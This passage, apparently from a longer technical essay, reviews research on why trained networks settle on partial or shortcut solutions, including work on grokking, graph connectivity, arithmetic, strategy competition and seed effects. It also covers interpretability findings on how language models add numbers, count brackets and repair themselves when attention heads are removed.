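Kövér and colleagues' conclusion that functions below the threshold are unlearnable needs qualification. In the two-weight network described earlier, the exact solutions to ab = c form a curve, which has no area, yet gradient descent without weight decay can get as close to it as we like. A network close to an exact solution might be right on every string of practical length and fail only on much longer ones. The theorem is therefore more informative about strings of unlimited length than about strings of 20 bits. Kövér and colleagues do find that the preference for low sensitivity persists after training, which supports a link between random initialization and what training finds.

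What a transformer can express also depends on whether a small constant is idealised as zero. Transformers divide their internal vectors by a measure of their spread, and the constant is included in the divisor to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that if the constant is positive, the only Boolean functions a transformer of this kind can compute with a fixed safety margin on arbitrarily long strings are those that always give the same answer. The contrast between Majority and parity appears only when the constant is zero.

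### Recovering logic circuits

A network can also fit its training data and still compute the wrong function on new inputs. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) tested this with data from random five-layer logic circuits. Each circuit turned one string of 32 bits into another, using gates that copy a bit, combine two bits with AND or OR, or take the majority of three. The learner saw only pairs of input and output strings. The circuit itself was a perfect solution, so one was known to exist.

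Elser and Lal compared gradient descent with a method that has no loss. Every unit in their network outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The method treats each unit on each training example as a separate small problem and imposes two sets of constraints. Set A requires each unit's output to agree with its own inputs and weights. Set B requires one unit's output to equal the next unit's input, and each unit to use the same weights on every example. If z is the list of all the variables, and z_A and z_B are the nearest lists that satisfy each set, a step is

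new z = z + β(z_A − z_B)

where β is the step size. The search ends when z_A and z_B coincide. The distance between them can grow along the way, which lets the search leave arrangements where the two sets of constraints conflict.

Set A also requires every weighted sum to be at least a minimum distance from zero, which forces the gates to be simple. In these experiments, a unit has 33 inputs, the squares of its weights add up to 33, and the minimum distance is √(33/3), or about 3.3. Three equal weights of 3.3 pass because their sum is at least 3.3 in size, whatever the sign of each term. Five equal weights fail because each would be about 2.6, and their sum can be that small.

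The constraint method's results changed sharply at around 256 training examples. With that many or more, its accuracy on new inputs seemed to be approaching 100%. Gradient descent, also limited to a million steps, showed no such threshold and no sign of approaching 100%.

The experiment shows that a few hundred examples contained enough information to predict new outputs far better than the gradient-trained networks did. Those networks might still have reached the lowest possible training loss, because many functions agree on 256 examples and differ elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show that the constraint method searches better in general, because its margin rule allowed only gates of the kind that had produced the data, whereas gradient descent trained an ordinary network without that restriction. Elser and Lal call their gradient runs baselines, and a fairer test would give both methods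 the same restriction.

### Do similar losses mean that training finds the best weights?

No one has a hand-built solution to compare with a large language model. Training runs from different random seeds end with nearly the same loss, but in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Kaarel Hänni rejects the inference that they have therefore reached the lowest possible loss.

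In the earlier example, 10,000 structures each had a 50% chance of forming, so every run formed about half of them. If each structure lowers the loss by the same amount, a network with all of them would achieve twice the usual reduction. The chance that a random start produces such a network is 1 in 2^10,000. A thousand runs would therefore reach similar losses, all far from the best possible.

If there are n structures and each forms with probability q, the typical spread between runs, relative to the average reduction in loss, is

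√((1 − q)/(n·q))

With q = 0.5, that is 1% for 10,000 structures and 32% for ten. Seeds should therefore matter much more in small networks, and they do. Only about one in ten of the 75-parameter adders succeeded, and only 13% of Huang and colleagues' student networks matched a teacher of the same size. The failed runs certainly missed better weights. This fits Hänni's account, but it doesn't prove that a large network consists of many independent structures. Runs will differ more than the formula predicts if some structures make others more likely to form, and less if structures compensate for one another.

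Hänni also offers a counterexample from research on "lottery tickets", which are small subnetworks found inside a trained network. As Hänni recalls the findings, removing all the other connections and retraining the subnetwork from new random weights gives a much worse loss than the subnetwork can achieve, so gradient descent fails to find the better weights. But this is evidence about training a sparse network alone. The full network has many more connections, which may be why training it finds good weights.

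Hänni makes an exception for the training loss of networks with far more weights than they need to fit their data. As the theorems about very wide networks suggest, these networks may well have similar training losses because they have all reached the lowest possible loss.

In a reply, Simon-Pepin Lehalleur reads Hänni as claiming that the course of training strongly affects a network's weights but has little effect on the function it computes. Two networks can have similar losses but make mistakes on different inputs, so similar losses alone don't show that they compute similar functions. The text classifiers that Saphra and her co-authors trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently, so at least in that case the function depended on the training run.

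## Why do partly successful solutions persist through training?

A trained network often ends up with a solution that works on most inputs, even though better weights exist for the same network. Such a solution can last because it lowers the loss on the training data, because its loss is about as low as the better solution's, or because the network learned it first and that prevented it from learning the alternatives. Longer training removes some of these solutions. For example, networks that have memorised their training examples often switch to a general method eventually if they have enough examples. But a shortcut that keeps lowering the loss can last indefinitely, and longer training sometimes removes the solution that people wanted.

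### A shortcut that the data reward

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes are connected. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. Training used a billion graphs, each only once.

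On new random graphs, the networks almost always got every pair right. When the researchers tried graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes each, the share of graphs without a mistake fell to nearly zero. The same happened with two separate cliques, groups where every node has an edge to every other. The measure is strict, since one error among a graph's 190 pairs counts as failure, but the drop is still large. Neither adding layers nor an extensive search over training settings fixed the problem.

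A two-layer network should be able to handle these chains. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them. They prove that some setting of the weights lets an L-layer model solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of edges on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. For two layers the limit is 9, the diameter of a ten-node chain.

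The limit triples with each layer because attention multiplies three copies of its input together. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself k times gives a table, Aᵏ, whose entry for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart. The network starts from h = [I, A], where I is the table that pairs each node only with itself. With the simplest suitable weights, and leaving out a scaling factor, the first layer computes

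h·hᵀ·h = (I + A²)·[I, A] = [I + A², A + A³]

The A³ term covers distances of up to three. The second layer does the same to tables that already reach three steps, extending the range to nine. Ye and colleagues also prove that no setting with non-negative weights can do better, because the network always fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

Renaming the nodes of a graph does not change which of them are connected. If every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are non-negative, the weights split into two parts, which Ye and colleagues call channels. The algorithmic channel passes information only along edges, as in the calculation above. The heuristic channel ignores the layout of the graph and uses only how many neighbours each node has. In its simplest form, it gives nodes i and j the score

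d_i · d_j

where d is a node's number of neighbours, counting the node itself. Two nodes with many neighbours therefore get a high score. This is a reasonable guess in a random graph, where such nodes usually belong to the same large cluster. In two cliques of ten nodes it is useless, because every node has d = 10 and every pair scores 100, whether or not the two nodes are in the same clique. In two chains, any two inner nodes score 9.

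The training data included graphs that a two-layer network cannot solve with the algorithmic channel alone. If two connected nodes are 12 steps apart, that channel gives them a score of zero, and only the heuristic channel can lower the loss on the pair. The pull from such pairs can be strong. In the loss that Ye and colleagues analysed, if φ is the probability the network gives to a connection, the slope with respect to the pair's score is proportional to

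−(1 − φ)/φ for a connected pair, and 1 for an unconnected pair

At φ = 0.01, a connected pair has 99 times as much influence as an unconnected one, so a modest number of distant pairs can outweigh many pairs for which the neighbour-counting rule is wrong.

Graphs within the network's capacity have the opposite effect. The algorithmic channel already handles their connected pairs, so the heuristic channel mostly adds false connections, which raise the loss. Ye and colleagues prove that training eliminates the heuristic channel when this penalty outweighs the reward. The proof assumes the simplified network, but they also observed the split into channels in networks trained without restrictions on the weights. Both channels grew at first, and in a one-layer network the heuristic channel began to shrink after about 200 of 10,000 steps.

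A simple remedy suggested by the theory is to remove the training graphs that are too wide for the network. When the researchers trained a one-layer network only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less succeeded on the two-chain graphs and also did better on cliques. Even with a small proportion of wider graphs left in, the simplified network made no mistakes on chains as long as the algorithmic channel's share stayed above roughly 90%. But filtering too much did harm. One-layer networks, whose capacity was 3, handled short chains but failed on longer ones when trained only on graphs of diameter 2 or less.

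The failure of deeper networks is harder to explain. Three layers can cover a distance of 27, and no shortest path in a 20-node graph has more than 19 edges, so all the training graphs would have been within the network's capacity. Part of the reason may be that training also requires graphs at the limit of that capacity, and 20-node graphs are too small to reach the limit for three layers.

The neighbour-counting rule probably lowers the two-layer network's loss on the original training data, because without it the network would miss the distant pairs. The two channels together may even be close to optimal for those data, although the rule is a poor way to decide whether nodes are connected. More training on the same mixture of graphs would therefore not push the network to drop the rule.

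### Digit order in addition

The format of the data can also make a good method hard to learn. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. When the examples used ordinary notation, such as 128+367=495, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. Reversing the digits of the answer, as in 128+367=594, made accuracy rise steeply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and reach almost 100%.

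The network writes the answer from left to right, so in ordinary notation the first digit it writes can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 445 + 354 is 799, but 446 + 354 is 800. In reversed notation, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in the same column and the carry from the previous column. The five-parameter adder also works in this order.

The reversed examples also had a marker at each end, which the ordinary ones lacked, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reversal. Lee and colleagues had noticed earlier that padding the numbers to a fixed length helped with both formats. The 85% plateau appeared as the amount of data increased, so it does not show whether longer training on the same examples would have helped.

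Reversing the digits did not produce a fully general method either. When the researchers left out all examples with a 5 in the units place, the network got only 66% of such sums right. Writing out the intermediate steps in detail cut the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy to about 1,000.

### When memorising costs about as little

In 2021, researchers reported that a small network can get every training example right but fail on new ones, then start getting the new ones right after much more training. This delayed improvement is called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between two kinds of circuit. The paper's main task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, with 113² = 12,769 possible questions. One circuit memorises the answers to the training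 questions, and the other computes the answer to any question.

One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives the right answer a higher score with the same total weight size. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still lower the prediction loss by raising those scores, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can therefore reduce the overall loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one. In one run, the network was perfect on the training examples by step 200. Its loss on new questions began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

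Varma and colleagues tested which conditions this requires by simulating each circuit as a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. Each strength was the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network described earlier, so a circuit that started with smaller weights grew more slowly. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general circuit was slower to learn but more efficient. The general circuit never grew if it was less efficient, and the network generalised without a delay if both circuits grew at the same speed.

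The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store another answer for each new example, whereas the general circuit already covers it. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough real sums for the general circuit to dominate. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce a given score, while the general networks did not. Memorising therefore takes smaller weights than the general circuit on small datasets and larger weights on large ones, with a critical size in between where the two need about the same.

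Near that size, the outcome depends on how the penalty grows with a circuit's strength. Suppose that the strengths g of the general circuit and m of the memorising circuit must add up to 10, and that the penalty is

c_G·g² + c_M·m²

The penalty is smallest when c_G·g = c_M·m. If c_G and c_M are equal, both circuits get a strength of 5. If c_M is three times c_G, the general circuit gets 7.5 and the memorising circuit still gets 2.5. But if the penalty is instead c_G·g + c_M·m, as it is when each circuit consists of two weights in series, the circuit with the smaller coefficient gets all the strength, however small the difference. Varma and colleagues prove that both a mixture and a single surviving circuit are possible in their simulation.

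Mixtures occur in real networks, and Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or about 12% to 16% of all the questions. In at least six runs (3%), accuracy on new questions rose late and only to a middling level, including one run that reached 83%. The result was rare even though the researchers had picked dataset sizes where they thought it could happen.

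Many other networks stayed at a middling level for a long time before improving. One, trained on 1,532 examples, rose to about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million and then reached 100%. The researchers suspect that each rise came from a more efficient general circuit that took longer to learn. They would expect many of the semi-grokked networks to generalise fully with more training, so a middling result can be temporary even when it lasts a very long time.

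With too little data, longer training has the opposite effect. Varma and colleagues took networks that answered every question correctly and trained them further on a small subset of the questions. The networks still got the training examples right, but their accuracy on the other questions fell, often to almost zero. With 800 to 1,000 examples, some settled at about 70%. This reversal, called ungrokking, also occurred on other arithmetic tasks. The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because changing the strength raises or lowers the penalty on both circuits together.

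The results also depended on the starting weights. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70%, at least twice as many as the networks that started with the general circuit. On small datasets, starting with the general circuit also led to a lower training loss. Training from random weights had therefore missed better weights, although training on small datasets is so slow that some of those runs may not have finished. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

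A larger problem for their theory is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits, but they did not test this. They also point out that these arithmetic tasks have two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning, so similar competition there would not necessarily produce such a sudden change.

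### A strategy that came first

The masked language model in Saphra's example is BERT. She and her co-authors trained several copies of it for *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). The loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on words with a direct grammatical link to the word being processed. In a phrase about a bird that builds ugly nests, the words linked to "nests" would be "builds" and "ugly". Accuracy on a test of difficult grammar improved soon afterwards.

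To find out whether this syntactic attention helped, the researchers added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The most successful version of temporary suppression set λ to zero after 3,000 steps and continued with ordinary training.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss at 100,000 steps | Prediction loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
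|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 77% |

Chen and colleagues found that suppressing the structure throughout training made the model worse at grammar and at prediction in general, so the structure is useful. But promoting it throughout also made prediction worse, which suggests that it competes with other useful mechanisms. More of it isn't necessarily better for grammar either, because when they promoted it, grammar accuracy began to improve before the structure had finished forming. They suggest that it only needs to reach some threshold.

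The benefit of brief suppression was small and disappeared by 300,000 steps. The researchers had also chosen the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, and choosing the best of several versions tends to exaggerate a gain. The experiment is therefore evidence that early syntactic attention slows the learning of something else, but not that it leaves the final model worse. After long training, however, the briefly suppressed model and the ordinary one differed more in their predictions than two ordinary models with different seeds did on average.

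Longer suppression gives better evidence that one strategy can block another. Without syntactic attention, the model began to learn an alternative at about 6,000 steps. This alternative seems to rely on relevant words from anywhere in the passage, because the model improved first at using long stretches of context, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. If the researchers ended the suppression well before this point, syntactic attention appeared earlier and more strongly than usual. If they ended it afterwards, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does, and the model predicted missing words less well than an ordinary one. Ending it midway through the change gave the worst results.

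In that experiment, the network learned the alternative strategy first, which prevented it from developing the more useful syntactic structure. Chen and colleagues made their main comparison at 100,000 steps, so the structure might still develop with more training.

They also suggest that a similar effect could explain why starting with simple examples rarely helps large models. Simple examples may encourage a simple strategy that later gets in the way. Zarechnev's successful curriculum for small adders started with carry-heavy sums instead, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it on its own.

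### Competing strategies with shared parts

A good strategy sometimes develops with the help of a competing strategy that later replaces it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). Each training example showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a new drawing of one of them, which the network had to label. The data included 12,800 kinds of character, each of which kept its label throughout training.

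The network could find the answer in two ways. It could look for the matching character in the example and copy the label next to it, which is a form of in-context learning. Or it could store each character's usual label in its weights and choose that label from the two available. Both methods work on the training data, so the researchers swapped the two labels to see which method the network used. A network that copies then gives the new label, while one that relies on its weights gives the old one.

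The network copied labels at first, then gradually switched to stored ones between about 3 million and 20 million training examples. Longer training therefore replaced the more flexible method, since only copying works when the labels are new.

The copying method uses the two-layer induction circuit described earlier. During the switch, the second-layer heads hardly changed, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the preceding token and began attending to their own position. The researchers confirmed this by combining second-layer weights from the end of training with first-layer weights from earlier checkpoints. Except at the very start of training, the combined networks behaved much like the original networks at those checkpoints. The second-layer heads persisted because they were useful to both strategies, though their role changed.

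Sharing these heads also helps explain why copying appeared at all. Singh and colleagues found that copying could not develop quickly by itself in this setting. The slower strategy helped build the second-layer heads, and copying then used them before the slower strategy was complete.

The finished network still depended on a two-layer arrangement that its final strategy doesn't strictly require, since a one-layer network can learn to use stored labels. When the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the information that the second-layer heads use to find tokens, accuracy on a test of the stored-label strategy dropped from 98.7% to 57.5%, with 50% expected by chance. The shared history is a plausible reason for this dependence, but that doesn't show that the two-layer arrangement is worse than a one-layer one.

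Changing the data so that the final drawing was identical to one of the two earlier ones made the network keep copying instead of switching. This is probably because it no longer had to recognise two different drawings as the same character.

Varma and colleagues proposed that efficiency could explain an earlier finding that in-context learning faded without weight decay and persisted with it. Singh and colleagues used Adam rather than AdamW, and in their experiment changing the data was enough to make copying persist. Weight decay may still favour copying, but it cannot be the only factor that determines which strategy lasts.

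### Different strategies from different seeds

The random starting weights can also determine which strategy a network learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines networks that could learn either a linear rule, based on word order, or a hierarchical rule, based on sentence structure. For example, a linear rule for forming English questions moves the first auxiliary verb, while a hierarchical rule moves the main one. Both rules turn "The dog has eaten" into the same question, but only the hierarchical rule gives a correct question for "The dog that can swim has eaten". Training data with mostly simple sentences leave both rules available.

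When 10% of the training sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on a test that distinguishes the rules jumped from near 0% to 80%. The average was misleading because individual networks scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Networks were more likely to learn the hierarchical rule when more of the sentences favoured it, but some learned the linear rule even when all of them did. The researchers suspect that these sentences were not varied enough.

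Larger networks did not solve the problem either. With 90% favourable sentences, most three-layer networks scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. The extra capacity of six-layer networks allowed them to apply a rule consistently. Most learned the right rule and scored 100%, but some learned the wrong one and scored 0%.

Chance also affects when language models acquire abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on Pythia models trained with ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns they depend on. The total loss can fall smoothly while this happens.

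A language model that lacks an ability at the end of training may acquire it with more training. But a network that scores 0% on the grammar test has already learned a competing rule. If that rule also fits all the training sentences, the prediction loss does little to push the network away from it.

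## How well do the mechanisms found inside language models work?

The neighbour-counting rule and the linear grammar rule appeared in networks trained for a single task. Language models trained on ordinary text or code rely on similar approximations, and researchers understand a few of these well enough to see where they fail. Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, adds small numbers by combining many rough rules. A small code model estimates how deeply a list is nested from the density of opening brackets. Both models usually get the right answer, but better mechanisms would avoid some of their mistakes. Judgments about other mechanisms are less certain, because the methods for finding them can hide what a component contributes or support conflicting descriptions of it.

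### Addition by many rough rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how four language models complete questions such as "226 − 68 =". It identifies the components involved by activation patching, which means running the model on one question while replacing a component's output with its output on another question. If the answer changes, the component matters. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on these questions.

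The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. Some neurons respond when a number or the answer falls in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and others when it has a certain digit in a certain place.

The sum 182 + 72 = 254 shows how such rules combine. One neuron in Llama3-8B's last layer responds to answers in the 250s and raises the scores of 250 to 259. A neuron in a middle layer responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 182 and 72 do. It can favour 254 only indirectly, through later neurons that use the fact that two such numbers add up to one with a remainder of 4. Other neurons respond to even numbers, whose sum must also be even. If each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it, some of the candidates score as follows.

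| Candidate | In the 250s | Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule is enough to identify 254, but it is the only number that satisfies all three. The real model combines many more neurons, and their contributions differ in size.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the models on numbers from 0 to 300, with these accuracies.

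| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores flatter the two weaker models, because the test ignored remainders and about half the answers were 0.

Ablations confirmed that the rules matter. Switching off every neuron that followed a given rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other questions by less. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each question reduced accuracy to almost zero.

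The questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less on the questions it got wrong. In the simplified example, 254 wins by a single point, so it ties with 244 if the rule for the 250s fails to respond. Each rule can be quite unreliable as long as the total usually favours the right answer.

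Llama3-70B is 19 points less accurate at division than Llama3-8B, even though it is almost nine times as large and presumably has room for a mechanism at least as good. This suggests that training can miss a better mechanism, but it is weak evidence because the short question format may also have lowered the larger model's accuracy.

The rules also seem to build up without a better method ever replacing them. In Pythia-6.9B, they already accounted for most of the arithmetic at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first became reasonably good at it. At each checkpoint, neurons that kept their rules until the end of training provided an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution to accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may settle too firmly on simple strategies they learn early.

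### Rules or a clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a tidier account of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number as a position on several circles, together with a position along a line. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of

360° × a/T

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, both 182 and 72 sit at 72°. Their angles add to 144°, the position of every number ending in 4. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

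To test this, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced that number's internal vector with a reconstruction of the original number's vector. Restoring the original vector itself raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A reconstruction from the circles and the line raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. The circles described how the model divides or solves simple equations less well, so they are not a complete account of its arithmetic.

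The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron tuned to one direction on the circle with period 5 responds to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, so Nikankin and colleagues would have classified it as following a remainder rule. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, grouped in clusters that each handle the sum for a different period. The model uses the same neurons for calendar questions. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of adding directly on a circle of 12 months. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for separate digits of the answer, which would also fit a representation built around the number 10.

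Some of the apparently unrelated rules may therefore be parts of one organised calculation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes it as several parallel computations that are individually ambiguous but together determine the answer, and argues that such a general mechanism is a reason to trust the model on new examples. But an organised calculation can still be imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured accuracies of 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J was right only 23% of the time with numbers up to 300, although the two groups may have worded their questions differently.

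### Carries in longer sums

Like the small transformers trained on ordinary notation, a language model that adds long numbers has to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models look only one column ahead. This usually works but fails when the digits in the next column add to 9. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units, which the model does not take into account. Here 7 + 5 produces a carry, so the answer is 402, whereas 147 + 252 is 399.

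In long random sums, one column in ten adds up to 9, and about half of those receive a carry. A model that looks only one column ahead, and assumes no carry when that column adds up to 9, would get about one digit in twenty wrong. The rule is therefore good enough for most digits but unreliable for whole answers, since a 20-digit sum would contain about one mistake on average.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of three or more ten-digit numbers. In its model of the errors, the network represents the carry as a continuous quantity and must round it down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits give 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the quantity is 1.51 and the carry into the hundreds column is 1. If they added up to 199, the quantity would be 1.99, and a small error could turn the carry into 2. The paper also found that a model can encode the correct answer internally but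 still write the wrong one, so an error can arise after a largely correct calculation.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits without writing out any steps. Carry mistakes and misaligned digits together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The evidence comes only from the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism produces the errors in every model.

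*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a competing explanation: attention becomes imprecise when a task involves many similar tokens. A formula based on this idea matched the error rates in several tasks, including some where the researchers had told the model which algorithm to follow. Imprecise attention would explain misaligned digits well. If so, the parts that add digits could be accurate but receive the wrong digits.

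Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the errors did not fit the rounding model. In small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a wrong digit near the end of the answer usually matched the correct digit in being odd or even. A random wrong digit would do so only four times in nine. A digit is determined by whether it is odd or even and by its remainder when divided by 5, so we would expect this pattern if the models tracked odd and even more reliably than the remainder. Nearer the front of the answer, the errors were more often carries that were off by one.

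### Counting brackets by averaging

Each neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections, which makes it hard to describe a circuit completely. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, but their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller.

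One task was to close a list. In Python, "[1, 2" needs one closing bracket and "[[1, 2" needs two. Gao and colleagues traced how a model chooses between them:

1. Each opening bracket switches on three entries in its token's vector, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives every token the same weight, so it computes the average of the detectors over the whole context. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the result is proportional to k/n, and the model uses it as an estimate of nesting depth.
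3. A head in layer 4 compares this estimate with a fixed threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

The threshold comes from the softmax in the attention head. Apart from the ordinary tokens, the head has a built-in alternative with a constant score c, called an attention sink. For a single token with score s, the share of attention that goes to the token instead of the sink is

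eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ)

This is above 99% when s is 5 above c and below 1% when s is 5 below c, so a modest change in the depth estimate can switch the head on or off.

The weakness is in the averaging. Nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, regardless of the text's length, but k/n shrinks as the text gets longer and rises with any opening bracket, including one outside the list. With an illustrative threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave as follows.

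| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written | Closing brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues found both of the predicted failures. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. In very long nested lists, the model wrote one bracket instead of two, and these failures closely tracked how much its depth estimate had weakened. They tested the complete model, not just the circuit, so the rest of the network did not correct the errors. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

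A better mechanism is easy to describe. Suppose each opening bracket contributes +1, each closing bracket −1 and a marker at the start of the text −1.5. The average is then

(opening brackets − closing brackets − 1.5) / n

which is positive when at least two brackets are open and negative otherwise, whatever the length of the text. Stray brackets in comments would still fool this version, and its safety margin would shrink in long texts, but it would not systematically mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

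The trained circuit is therefore only adequate at estimating depth, but the better mechanism might not lower the training loss. If long lists and stray brackets were rare in the training data, handling them correctly would help little. Training also limited the number of non-zero weights, so any extra weights for this circuit would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

The same kind of training can produce much better circuits. To close a string, a model has to use the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One of the sparse models does this almost perfectly with only nine connections, by finding the opening mark and copying its type. An attention head can find and copy a single token directly, whereas counting with averages is awkward.

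### Backup heads and self-repair

Even the sparse model contains some duplication. Layer 3 repeats the depth estimate from layer 2 and is useful mainly because it strengthens that estimate. When Gao and colleagues replaced this part of layer 3's output with a simple multiple of layer 2's, the loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed it.

The best-known case of duplication comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name, "Ana", to the end. When the researchers switched these heads off, other heads, called backup heads, began to copy the name instead.

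Backup heads are easy to miss when heads are removed one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, all but the name movers, by how much removing each head alone affected performance on the task. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Ranking the heads by how much each one's contribution grew after the name movers were removed raised this figure to 94%.

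McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 when they removed whole layers, and researchers now call the effect self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it across ordinary text. They measured a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's score. They then replaced the head's output with one from an unrelated text and calculated

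self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

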